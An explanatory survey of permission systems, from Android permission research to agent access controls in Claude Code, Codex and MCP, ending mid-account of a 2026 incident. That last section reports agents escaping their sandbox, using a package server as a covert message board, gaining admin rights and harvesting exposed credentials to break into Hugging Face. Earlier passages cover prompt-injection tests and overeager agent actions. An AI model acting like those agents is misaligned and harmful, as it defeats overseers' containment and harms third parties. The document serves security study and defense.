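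Odersky and colleagues in effect give the programmer a role again. For an agent that compares confidential contracts, they define an environment containing a document database, one output file, a comparison tool and a model with no tools of its own, and a person reviews it before the agent starts. The shared library is about 1,000 lines of code, and each of the two customer service domains in their tests needed a few hundred more. That is a reasonable amount of work for a company that compares contracts every week. For the sales chart, somebody would first have to work out what the agent might need, which is much of the job they wanted the agent to do.

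## Mobile permission models and how people answer permission requests

The developer of a phone app declares in advance everything the app might need to use, and the user approves or refuses the sensitive items. Researchers have studied both decisions since at least 2011. Their findings matter for agents because many agents also rely on a user to approve risky actions.

### How a phone limits an app

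*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) explains that Android runs each app under its own low-privilege user ID, so by default an app can open only its own files. An app needs a permission to use anything outside its sandbox, such as the camera. Each app ships with a file called the manifest, in which the developer must list every permission the app might request.

According to Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, the system grants low-risk "normal" permissions automatically at installation. "Dangerous" permissions, such as those for location, contacts and the microphone, require the user's approval through a dialog that Android draws and the app can't customize. The dialog names the type of access but doesn't explain why the app needs it, so Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions* advises developers to give the reason on a separate screen first.

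An app could bypass any check in its own code, so Android checks permissions in a separate system process.

A reviewer can thus read the list of permissions in the manifest before the app runs. If *M* is the set of permissions in the manifest and $G_t$ is the set the app holds at time *t*, then $G_t \subseteq M$ until an update changes *M*. The manifest limits the app's permissions but not its authority. For example, an app without the camera permission can still open the phone's own camera app to take a picture.

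### From installation to the time of use

Early versions of Android showed the user the whole list at installation. The user could accept all of it or cancel, and an approval lasted as long as the app stayed on the phone. Later versions, as the Android Open Source Project, Android Developers and the Android Developers Blog (2021) describe them, moved the decision to the time of use and made more approvals temporary:

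| Android version | Change |
|---|---|
| 5.1 and earlier | The user accepts all dangerous permissions when installing or updating the app |
| 6.0 | The app requests dangerous permissions while it runs, and the user can withdraw them later |
| 10 | Using the phone's location in the background requires a separate permission |
| 11 | The user can choose "Only this time" for location, microphone and camera; the system removes sensitive permissions from apps that go unused for a few months |
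| 12 | Unused apps also go into "hibernation", a further restriction |
| 13 | An app can give up permissions it no longer needs |

Apple's iOS asked for permission at the time of use before Android did. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) reports that, at that time, iOS asked the user the first time an app requested one of a handful of data types, such as location, contacts or photos. An approval also covered the app's later requests for the same data.

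### Groups and updates

Android sorts related permissions into groups to reduce the number of dialogs. For example, the permissions to send and receive text messages might belong to the same group. The dialog names the group rather than the individual permission.

At first, approving one permission for an Android app also gave it the others in the same group. Apps built for Android 8 or later get only the permission they request. In Mozilla's *Review Permissions usage for Android 8 behaviour changes*, a Firefox developer notes that permission to write to the phone's storage would no longer include permission to read from it.

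The app now has to request the other permissions, but the user may never see those requests. According to a comment in Android's source code, republished in the e Foundation's version of the system, Android may grant a permission automatically if the app already holds another from the same group. Suppose a user lets an app receive text messages so that it can read a login code. If the app later requests permission to send texts, Android may grant it without asking the user. The settings screen might not show the change, because it usually lists a group as granted if the app holds any permission in it.

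An update can also add permissions to the manifest. In 2011, Android did not install such updates automatically, and Felt, Chin and colleagues pointed out that this gave developers a reason to request permissions before they needed them. Google later let updates install automatically if the new permissions fell within groups the user had already accepted. SC Magazine's *Google Play store update means Android app permissions can be changed* reports that a Reddit user tested the new rule by publishing an app and then updating it. The new version could make calls, send texts and format the file system, and the store showed no prompt to approve these permissions.

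A strict rule for updates encourages apps to request many permissions at the start, while a loose rule lets the list grow unnoticed. Asking for a permission when it is first needed avoids some of this conflict. According to meumobi's *android app auto update permissions* (2017), apps built for Android 6.0 or later can update without a permission review and ask when they first use a new permission. This doesn't cover new permissions in groups the user has already approved. 9to5Google's *Google Play restores the app permissions list* quotes a store notice that updates "may automatically add additional capabilities within each group."

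### Requesting too much and reading too little

To find out how many Android apps requested more permissions than they used, Felt, Chin and colleagues first had to work out what each permission was for. Android's documentation listed permission requirements for 78 functions, but the researchers' tests found them for 1,259. They then built Stowaway, a program that identifies the functions an app calls and compares the permissions those functions need with the ones in the app's manifest.

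Felt, Chin and colleagues found that about a third of the 940 apps they tested requested at least one permission they did not need. More than half of these apps had only one extra permission, and 6 percent had more than four. The researchers attributed most of this to confusion. Some developers copied bad advice from message boards or forgot to remove a permission after testing. Of the apps that requested camera access unnecessarily, 81 percent opened the phone's own camera app, which already had the permission.

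Researchers can do this kind of audit because an app's code is complete before anyone installs it. Even so, Stowaway had difficulty analyzing apps that chose which functions to call while running. When the researchers checked 40 apps by hand, they found three false alarms, two of them from apps that ran shell commands. The same audit would be much less reliable for a coding agent.

Approval at installation also depends on users reading the list of permissions. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed another 25. In the survey, 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers asked the interviewees to install a coupon app and talk through what they were doing. Of the 24 who had installed apps before, four looked at the permissions, ten knew they were there but ignored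 them, and ten had never noticed them.

Many users also misunderstood what the permissions meant. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers contained at least one correct option. Some of the confusion came from Android's wording. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32 percent of respondents thought it let the app charge their credit card, while only 35 percent knew that it let the app make calls.

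About a fifth of the interviewees noticed permissions and understood them reasonably well. Felt, Ha and colleagues suggested that this minority could protect other users by writing reviews, which 22 of the 25 interviewees read before installing an app. That can work for phones because many people install the same app. An agent's request usually concerns one user's task, so there are no earlier users who could have warned about it.

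### Requests that users would have refused

Asking for permission at the time of use should help when the user can see what the app is doing, but apps often use their permissions out of the user's sight. Wijesekera and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones that logged each use of a permission, and the participants used them as their main phones for a week. The phones recorded 27 million uses, or more than 100,000 per person per day. In 60 percent of cases the screen was off, and in 75 percent the user had no sign that the app was running.

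At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had used one of 12 sensitive permissions. Participants would have blocked 149 of these 423 requests (35 percent), and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. In about half of the 149 cases, they didn't think the app needed the access. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," said one. Participants answered afterward, when researchers had drawn their attention to the requests, so they might have approved more in the middle of a game.

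Android could not reasonably have asked about every request, because apps requested the 12 sensitive permissions an average of 213 times an hour per person, or about once every 17 seconds. Wijesekera and colleagues also objected to asking only the first time, as iOS did. A user might share their location with a map app while looking for a restaurant, then be surprised that the app also checks it at night. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposed a model that would ask again only when the circumstances had changed. The most useful clues were which app the user had open and whether the requesting app was visible.

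Some permissions also gave apps more information than their names suggested. Nearly all of the apps' location requests were for information about cell towers or nearby Wi-Fi networks, which apps could use to work out roughly where the phone was. The GPS icon appeared for only 0.04 percent of these requests.

### Letting the user's own action grant access

Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012), in *User-Driven Access Control*, tried to do without most of these questions. A user who presses a camera button has already shown that they want a picture. In the system they built, the app leaves space for the button but a trusted camera program draws it. If a user presses the button in a chat app:

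1. The operating system checks that the press came from the user and passes it to the camera program.
2. The camera program takes one picture.
3. The operating system delivers the picture to the chat app.

The chat app never gets access to the camera itself, so it can't take another picture later. It is much like the word processor that receives a document when the user picks it from a list. The chat app also can't press the button or draw over it. The button stays inactive until it has been fully visible for a fifth of a second, which makes it harder for an app to place it under a finger that is about to tap something else.

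The design fits what people expect. In a survey of 186 people, most thought an app should not be able to use the camera or send a text until they pressed the relevant button. Most also believed, wrongly, that apps on their phones already worked this way.

Most phone apps could get access to sensitive resources through a user's actions, such as pressing a location button, instead of having permanent access. Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps and found that 62 percent of their uses of sensitive resources directly followed a user's action. They estimated that 95 of the apps could manage without permanent access, given some additions such as a way for users to schedule regular backups. The other five included apps that had to react to events such as an incoming text. A dishonest developer could still trick people into granting access, for example by using location buttons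 as the circles in tic-tac-toe.

Agents resemble the five exceptions more than the other 95 apps. A user who attaches a spreadsheet to a message grants access to it through an ordinary action, but the user clicks nothing when an agent queries a database on its own to find the error in a sales chart. If the agent controls the mouse, the operating system also has to tell its clicks from the user's.

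### Rules that users write for agents

Users who can't approve each action as it happens could instead write rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant as it took 18 actions over one day, including sorting email and arranging a trip. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were "overreach", meaning that they went beyond those tasks. The assistant tried to:

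- call the airport to confirm the flight
- buy travel insurance for $12
- permanently delete an old work timesheet
- read recent bank transactions
- post publicly that the user was traveling
- buy a $25 airport lounge pass
- read private messages

Yan compared three ways of handling permissions. In the first, participants approved or denied every action. In the second, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let eight run and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions outside these categories, such as searching the inbox, ran automatically.

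| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules protected participants least. After adjustments, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring users to approve every action, and 14.5 points less than the model's review. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The model's review also gave limited protection, because users approved nearly half of the cases of overreach even though the model had referred every one to them.

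The main weakness of the rules was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Users approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The problem was clearest in the private information category, where both actions were overreach and a "never" rule would have blocked nothing else. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category, and of those, 15 let the assistant read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their private messages.

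Participants didn't always stick to their earlier preferences. Before the simulation, Yan had asked them about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant was later asked to approve something they had said the assistant should never do, and in 24 of those they approved it. All three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

These numbers have some limitations. Participants who chose "never" saw no prompts in that category, so those who did see them may have been more permissive. That could help explain the 67 percent approval rate, but not the low share of overreach blocked, which includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Calling the airport is also fairly harmless, and nearly everyone approved it. Without that action, the approval rates would be 32, 40 and 61 percent, which is still a large gap. Yan recruited some of the third group separately after the random assignment, but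 the result was similar without them. Participants might also have been more careful if their own money or data had been at risk.

### Why agents are harder to supervise than apps

An app can request only the permissions its developer listed in the manifest before anyone installed it. An agent decides what to ask for during the task, and it often words the request itself. Android's dialogs use standard wording for a limited set of permissions, such as access to the phone's location. An agent's user may have to judge a shell command that nobody has written before, with only the model's explanation of why it is needed. If text on a malicious web page led the agent to make the request, that text may also have shaped the explanation.

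Yan's participants read a researcher's short, accurate descriptions in plain language and still approved much of the overreach. People may do worse at the harder task of judging an agent's descriptions of its own actions.

Refusals are also less final for agents than for mobile apps. Since Android 11, a user who denies an app a permission twice doesn't see that dialog again. An agent that is refused one command can request a different one with the same effect. To stop it from asking again, the harness would have to detect that the two commands are equivalent.

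Standard categories could make an agent's requests easier to judge, but someone or something has to sort the agent's actions into them. Android controls which apps can send texts by checking for permission when an app calls the functions that send them. Yan built a program that used a language model to classify tools by their names, descriptions and input schemas. In tests with simulated "never" rules, it failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that the rules should have blocked. It also ignored the arguments of individual calls, so a shell tool would get the same labels whether the command listed files or deleted them.

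Roesner and colleagues argued against showing manifests to users but thought they were useful for telling the operating system the maximum access an app could need. A developer could set a similar upper limit for an agent, so that a careless approval could not grant it access beyond that limit. The limit could be fairly low for an agent that only books meetings, but for an agent that is supposed to do whatever its user asks, it would have to include almost everything the user can do.

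## Access controls in agent frameworks

A coding agent usually has all of its user's access, so agent frameworks add several checks between the model's request and its effect on the computer. Each check uses different information, and none covers everything that matters about a request.

### One install command in Claude Code

Suppose a user asks Anthropic's Claude Code to add a chart to a web page, and the model decides to use a charting package that is new to the project. It requests the command `npm install` with the package's name. These layers can stop the command or limit what it does:

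| Layer | What it checks | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Whether the model has a shell tool | What the model would do with the tool |
| Deny, ask and allow rules | The text of the command | What the package's code does |
| Human or classifier | Whether the command fits the request | What the package's code does, unless the human looks it up |
| Sandbox | Which files the running command tries to reach | Whether the user wanted the package |
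| Network limits | Which servers the command contacts | Whether a download from an allowed server is safe |

According to Anthropic, a deny rule that contains only a tool's name, such as `Bash`, removes the tool from the model's context. The model then has no shell in which to request a package install. A rule with a pattern, such as `Bash(rm *)`, leaves the shell available and blocks matching commands.

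Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides the outcome. If a company denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command for Amazon's cloud service, a developer can't make an exception by allowing `Bash(aws s3 ls)`. Developers who build their own agents with the same software can program checks called "hooks", which run before all these rules.

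If no rule allows or denies the install, the permission mode determines who reviews it. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user, who may be able to choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves an allow rule for future sessions in the same repository. The `bypassPermissions` mode skips the prompts, but deny rules still apply.

Because the rules match text, they may miss a differently worded command that has the same effect. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends the sandbox for limits that have to hold.

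The sandbox limits a command while it runs, regardless of who approved it, so it also covers code that a package runs during installation. But the install needs network access, so someone has to let the command reach the package registry. The network limit can still stop the package's code from contacting other servers, but it doesn't block malicious packages on the allowed registry.

### Sandbox and approval settings in Codex

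OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for the sandbox and approvals. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) ran Codex CLI with the sandbox set to `workspace-write` and approvals set to `never`, so the agent could write to its workspace and never stopped to ask for approval. With those settings, a package install would work only if the sandbox already let the command reach the package registry, because nobody would be there to approve an exception.

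In the same paper, Claude Code ran with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off the prompts. Both agents worked without interruption, but only the Codex flags limited where the agent could write. In the version Bolin described, that limit did not apply to tools on outside servers.

Codex also has a Full Access mode and a mode called Auto-review.

### Approval habits

Asking about each command helps only if the user reads the question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so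 they don't approve everything they are asked about.

Many users had also arranged for Claude Code to ask less often. Anthropic published these figures, the first of them as of June 2026:

- 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed script interpreters such as Python, which in practice is nearly as broad.
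- 62 percent had used `bypassPermissions` or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25 percent of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a review by a second model, the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for people who would otherwise skip permissions. Claude Code runs read-only tools and anything covered by a narrow allow rule without review. It also edits files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect those edits later through version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and new sub-agents.

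Auto mode suspends any rule that allows all Python commands, because such a rule would let any Python program skip the classifier. It also suspends rules that allow the whole shell, other script interpreters or the scripts that package managers run. Narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, still apply. The broad rules are restored when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic concedes that any list of rules to suspend "will inevitably be incomplete".

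The review has two stages:

1. The classifier answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt.
2. If the answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for an action and keeps out instructions planted in a file or web page. Leaving out this text also removes useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse with the agent's messages and the tool results included. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked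 actions users had plainly asked for.

By default, auto mode lets the agent install packages already listed in the project's manifest. The new charting package isn't listed, so the classifier has to decide whether to allow it based on the request for a chart and the text of the install command.

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If a review fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action, according to Anthropic.

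### Error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real "overeager" actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Attempts to send out data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

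The second stage removed most of the wrong refusals but more than doubled the share of overeager actions that got through, to 17 percent, or about nine of the 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not asked for a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits. It describes auto mode as a substantial improvement on skipping permissions, but arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully.

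Ji, Li and colleagues published the first independent evaluation of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in April 2026. They wrote 128 prompts for tasks in managing software systems. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but didn't specify how far the agent could go or how much risk it could take. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81 percent of the ones it should have blocked. Part of the reason was that 93 of the 253 were file edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't review. Of the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9 percent of the acceptable ones.

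Ji and colleagues say that their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. The 81 percent figure is not an estimate for ordinary work, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since April. But both sets of results suggest that the classifier performs worst when it has to infer how much the user authorized.

### The August 2026 default

From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode. By late November, auto mode was the built-in default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic.

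The main evidence for the change was a study of 1,053 paid testers, who worked in an environment built for the purpose. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
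|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers became less careful during a session, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Yan's participants did better when they approved every action, but they answered only 18 prompts, all in plain language. The paid testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers at work may do better. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier than the tasks Ji and colleagues wrote.

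Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Auto mode was optional then, so the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

Two outside companies ran attacks for Anthropic. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the auto mode classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each combination of model and mode. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83 percent succeeded in Auto-review mode and 19.03 percent in Full Access mode. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published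 these results, so the Auto-review figure may be out of date. The Claude results also provide little evidence about auto mode itself, because only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded when permissions were bypassed and the classifier was not in use.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Claude Code and Codex can control what they send to a tool server, but the server also needs rules for what to accept. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes MCP's rules as built on OAuth 2.1 with coarse scopes. OAuth is a standard that lets a program use someone's account without their password. The user approves one or more "scopes", such as making transfers, and the program receives a token that covers them.

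A scope permits a type of operation without specifying its details. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can ask only whether the agent may make transfers, and if the user agrees, the token also covers other amounts and recipients. A scope for transfers of up to $500 would help a little, but the bank would need a separate scope for every combination of limit and recipient. A scope also can't specify in advance an amount that depends on another bank's answer.

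MCP's option to request more scopes during a task has drawbacks. Suppose an agent can read a project's issue tracker and now needs to close one issue. The harness asks the user to approve a write scope, and the agent continues with a token that includes it. The new scope may cover every issue in the project, and the token may keep it after the agent has closed that one issue. The request also interrupts the user at a point when approving is the quickest way to continue.

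An approval can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has permission to send a report to a specific recipient. If the contact changes while the message is queued, the assistant needs to check again before sending it.

### Authorizing a task or a resource

PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues propose in place of scopes, treats the user's task as the authorization. Their example is "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account":

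1. Chase's server uses a language model to translate the task into the call it should expect, which is a payment to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four.
2. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed "envelope" that records where the number came from.
3. The agent requests a payment of $100 and passes on the envelope as proof.
4. Chase checks the signature and the arithmetic, then accepts the payment. If the agent had requested $101, or a different recipient, Chase would have asked the user.

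In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 calls that departed from the user's task. At least three tool calls were needed for 44 of the ordinary tasks, so users would otherwise have had many intermediate steps to approve. PAuth requires every server to have a language model that translates the task correctly, and it assumes the task is unambiguous. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests credentials limited to one task, but it also avoids the problem of interpretation, because the researchers wrote the list of permitted actions for each task themselves.

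Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach permissions to resources. A calendar's developer arranges its contents in a hierarchy of years, months and days, and the user grants an action on part of it, such as reading June 2026. For every call, a function written by the developer returns the permissions that the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and lets the call through only if nothing remains:

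$$Need \setminus Granted = \varnothing$$

Suppose an agent wants to read events from January 1 to February 15, and the user has granted access to January. If the developer's function works in days, the agent still needs access to the first 15 days of February. If it works in months, the user has to reveal all of February for the agent to continue.

In AC4A's main demonstration, an agent plans a trip with a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. Permission to read the June calendar does not let the agent read July or add an event in June. Permission to search for flights does not let it book one, and permission to book Delta flight 1847 does not let it read the user's credit card. The same permissions work for an agent that uses a web browser, because AC4A hides the parts of the page that the agent may not use.

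The calendar's developer has to keep the function up to date, and a mistake could block legitimate calls or allow too much. Permissions also last until the user removes them, so an agent given write access to a date to move one meeting could later delete another meeting that day. Sharma and Grossman leave open how to find the right permissions for a task. AC4A can have a language model infer and grant permissions automatically, but they describe that mode as "not secure at all" beyond keeping a log.

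### Hiding risky tools

An agent summarizing an email doesn't need a tool for sending one. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) keep a risky tool off the model's list until the tool is on the best path to the goal and a trusted step has established a particular fact. For `send_email`, the trusted step must establish that the recipient has been confirmed.

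One test used 100 tools and an agent designed to obey every planted instruction if it had the necessary tool. All the attacks succeeded when the agent had every tool, 25 percent succeeded when it had only the useful ones, and none succeeded when the harness also withheld tools until a confirmation. With seven real language models, the success rates under the two restrictions were the same 25 percent and zero. The zero follows almost directly from the design, because an agent can't call a tool that the harness withholds. The restriction works only if attackers can't fake the confirmation, and it gives no protection once the tool is available, so an agent with a confirmed recipient could still send the wrong text.

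Most defenses against prompt injection assume a fixed and correct list of tools, as Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, point out. Their system first builds the list itself, by reading the agent's code and running the agent to see which tools respond. In 500 test configurations, it found 99.7 percent of the tools and invented none. While the agent works, AgenTRIM decides at each step which tools to offer:

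- If the agent proposes only read-only calls, it gets all the read-only tools.
- If it proposes only calls that change something, it gets just the tools for those calls.
- If it proposes a mixture, it gets the read-only tools and has to request the others again later.

A language model also reviews each call that would change something, using a short summary of the task so far. On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM let fewer attacks through than the test's four built-in defenses, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without protection. But AgenTRIM checks the tools before deployment, so someone has to repeat the check whenever a server adds a tool.

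### Elastic least privilege

Most work on agents enforces least privilege outside the model, as *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose also showing the model how risky its access is. In their example, a coding assistant uses GitHub with an older type of token that gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. It needs only two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository. A token limited to those tools would be safer, but the assistant could not use it for the user's next task, fixing a failing build, which requires writing code.

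In their design, an agent starts with a small baseline of access and borrows more for a limited time. Its owner sets the most it can borrow, and the organization forbids certain combinations outright. One such combination is untrusted input, private data and a channel to the outside. Borrowed access uses up a budget at this rate per minute:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{1-\phi} \sum_g h_g w_g$$

Here *w* is the power of each grant *g*, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. *h* starts at 1 and grows if the agent keeps asking for access. *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. The multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one of the three elements and 3 when it has two, and the system always refuses to grant the third.

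In the build example, the agent has already read public issues, which count as untrusted input, so reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository opens a channel to the outside, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes, then borrows write access for another six, at a slightly higher rate because this is its second request. It uses 93 units in total, whereas borrowing read and write access together for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

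These numbers are illustrative, and Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the design with real agents. They don't know whether a model would choose cheaper access if it could see the price. The refusals and time limits would work either way, as long as all of the agent's access goes through the system. They would also block some legitimate work. For example, an agent that had read both private code and public issues could not publish a cleaned-up version of that code without a special exception.

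### Wrong refusals, delays and unclear tasks

Even a low rate of wrong refusals adds up over a long task. At 0.4 percent, an agent that makes 250 harmless calls would have one refused on average. In auto mode the agent can usually retry, but an agent with a narrow credential may have to wait for a person. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* reports that its system failed half of the tasks that needed a risky tool when the penalty for such tools was too low, but none with a better setting. With that setting, the models used about 17 percent more tokens than with the simpler filter, partly because of the extra confirmation steps.

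Detailed rules also take work to write. According to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), errors in these rules can create vulnerabilities or break things that used to work, and narrow scopes can complicate a workflow.

Unclear requests are harder to handle. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Limiting the agent's permission to one job would not have helped if the agent had also chosen that job. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an agent restate an ambiguous task and ask the user to confirm it. That would work here because the user would notice the wrong name. It works less well for open-ended requests, like the earlier one to fix a sales chart.

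## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI described the environment in a technical report of August 26. It was safe only if four things were true of every agent:

- It could use the company's package server only to get software.
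- It could not reach the internet except where OpenAI allowed it.
- It could not communicate with agents working on other tasks.
- It had no credentials except the ones OpenAI gave it.

All four turned out to be false.

### The test environment

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, an isolated environment with tools such as a shell, Python and package installation. The exact settings depended on the task. Containers had no direct connection to the internet. When an agent installed a package, the request went to a server (Artifactory) inside OpenAI's network that could download packages from outside. Some tasks also allowed limited browsing through a separate web cache that OpenAI controlled.

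This design let agents install software without contacting public registries themselves. But every agent could reach the same server, and the server could reach the internet.

Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires the agent to use a particular vulnerability in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, carried out the rest.

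### Messages on the package server

Agents first wrote a file of their own to the package server on April 20. On May 8, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so it attacked the package server to try to get it. The attack failed but left a file on the server.

Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents were finding notes like this one and adding their own.

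The agents did not need to exploit a flaw to do this. OpenAI had given them a shared server credential so they could install packages, and it also let them write files that other agents could read. The access rules permitted the messages, although OpenAI had never authorized agents on separate tasks to work together.

On May 26, agents used a flaw in the server to make it contact internet addresses for them, relying partly on notes from the message board. The same day, agents on another workload misused the web cache. They found six Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and used them to create a repository on the site and set up a relay to other websites. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

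### Three warnings

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives further dates from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On June 11, OpenAI began training the highly persistent model, which had access to the package server and to the messages that earlier models had left there. On June 26, agents used another flaw to become administrators of the server, then installed add-ons that let them run commands on it. By July 4, they were using the server so heavily that it stopped working.

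OpenAI noticed some of this activity on three occasions before the attack on Hugging Face:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training continued |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board and as a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
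| July 5 | After the outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the server | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7 |

The responders on June 27 knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that neither the board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for the response on July 5. To fix the problems it had found, the response team removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and restricted the requests agents could make. The rebuild also erased the messages. However, every container could still reach a server with internet access.

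### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server on July 8, the day after the tests resumed. They also found a new way to leave messages, by writing them in folder names. This required only the minimal access needed to install packages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models.

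The attack then developed quickly:

- **July 9:** Agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running. It gave them a more convenient way to use the internet.
- **July 10:** An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, checked that they allowed writing to the site, and posted them on the message board.
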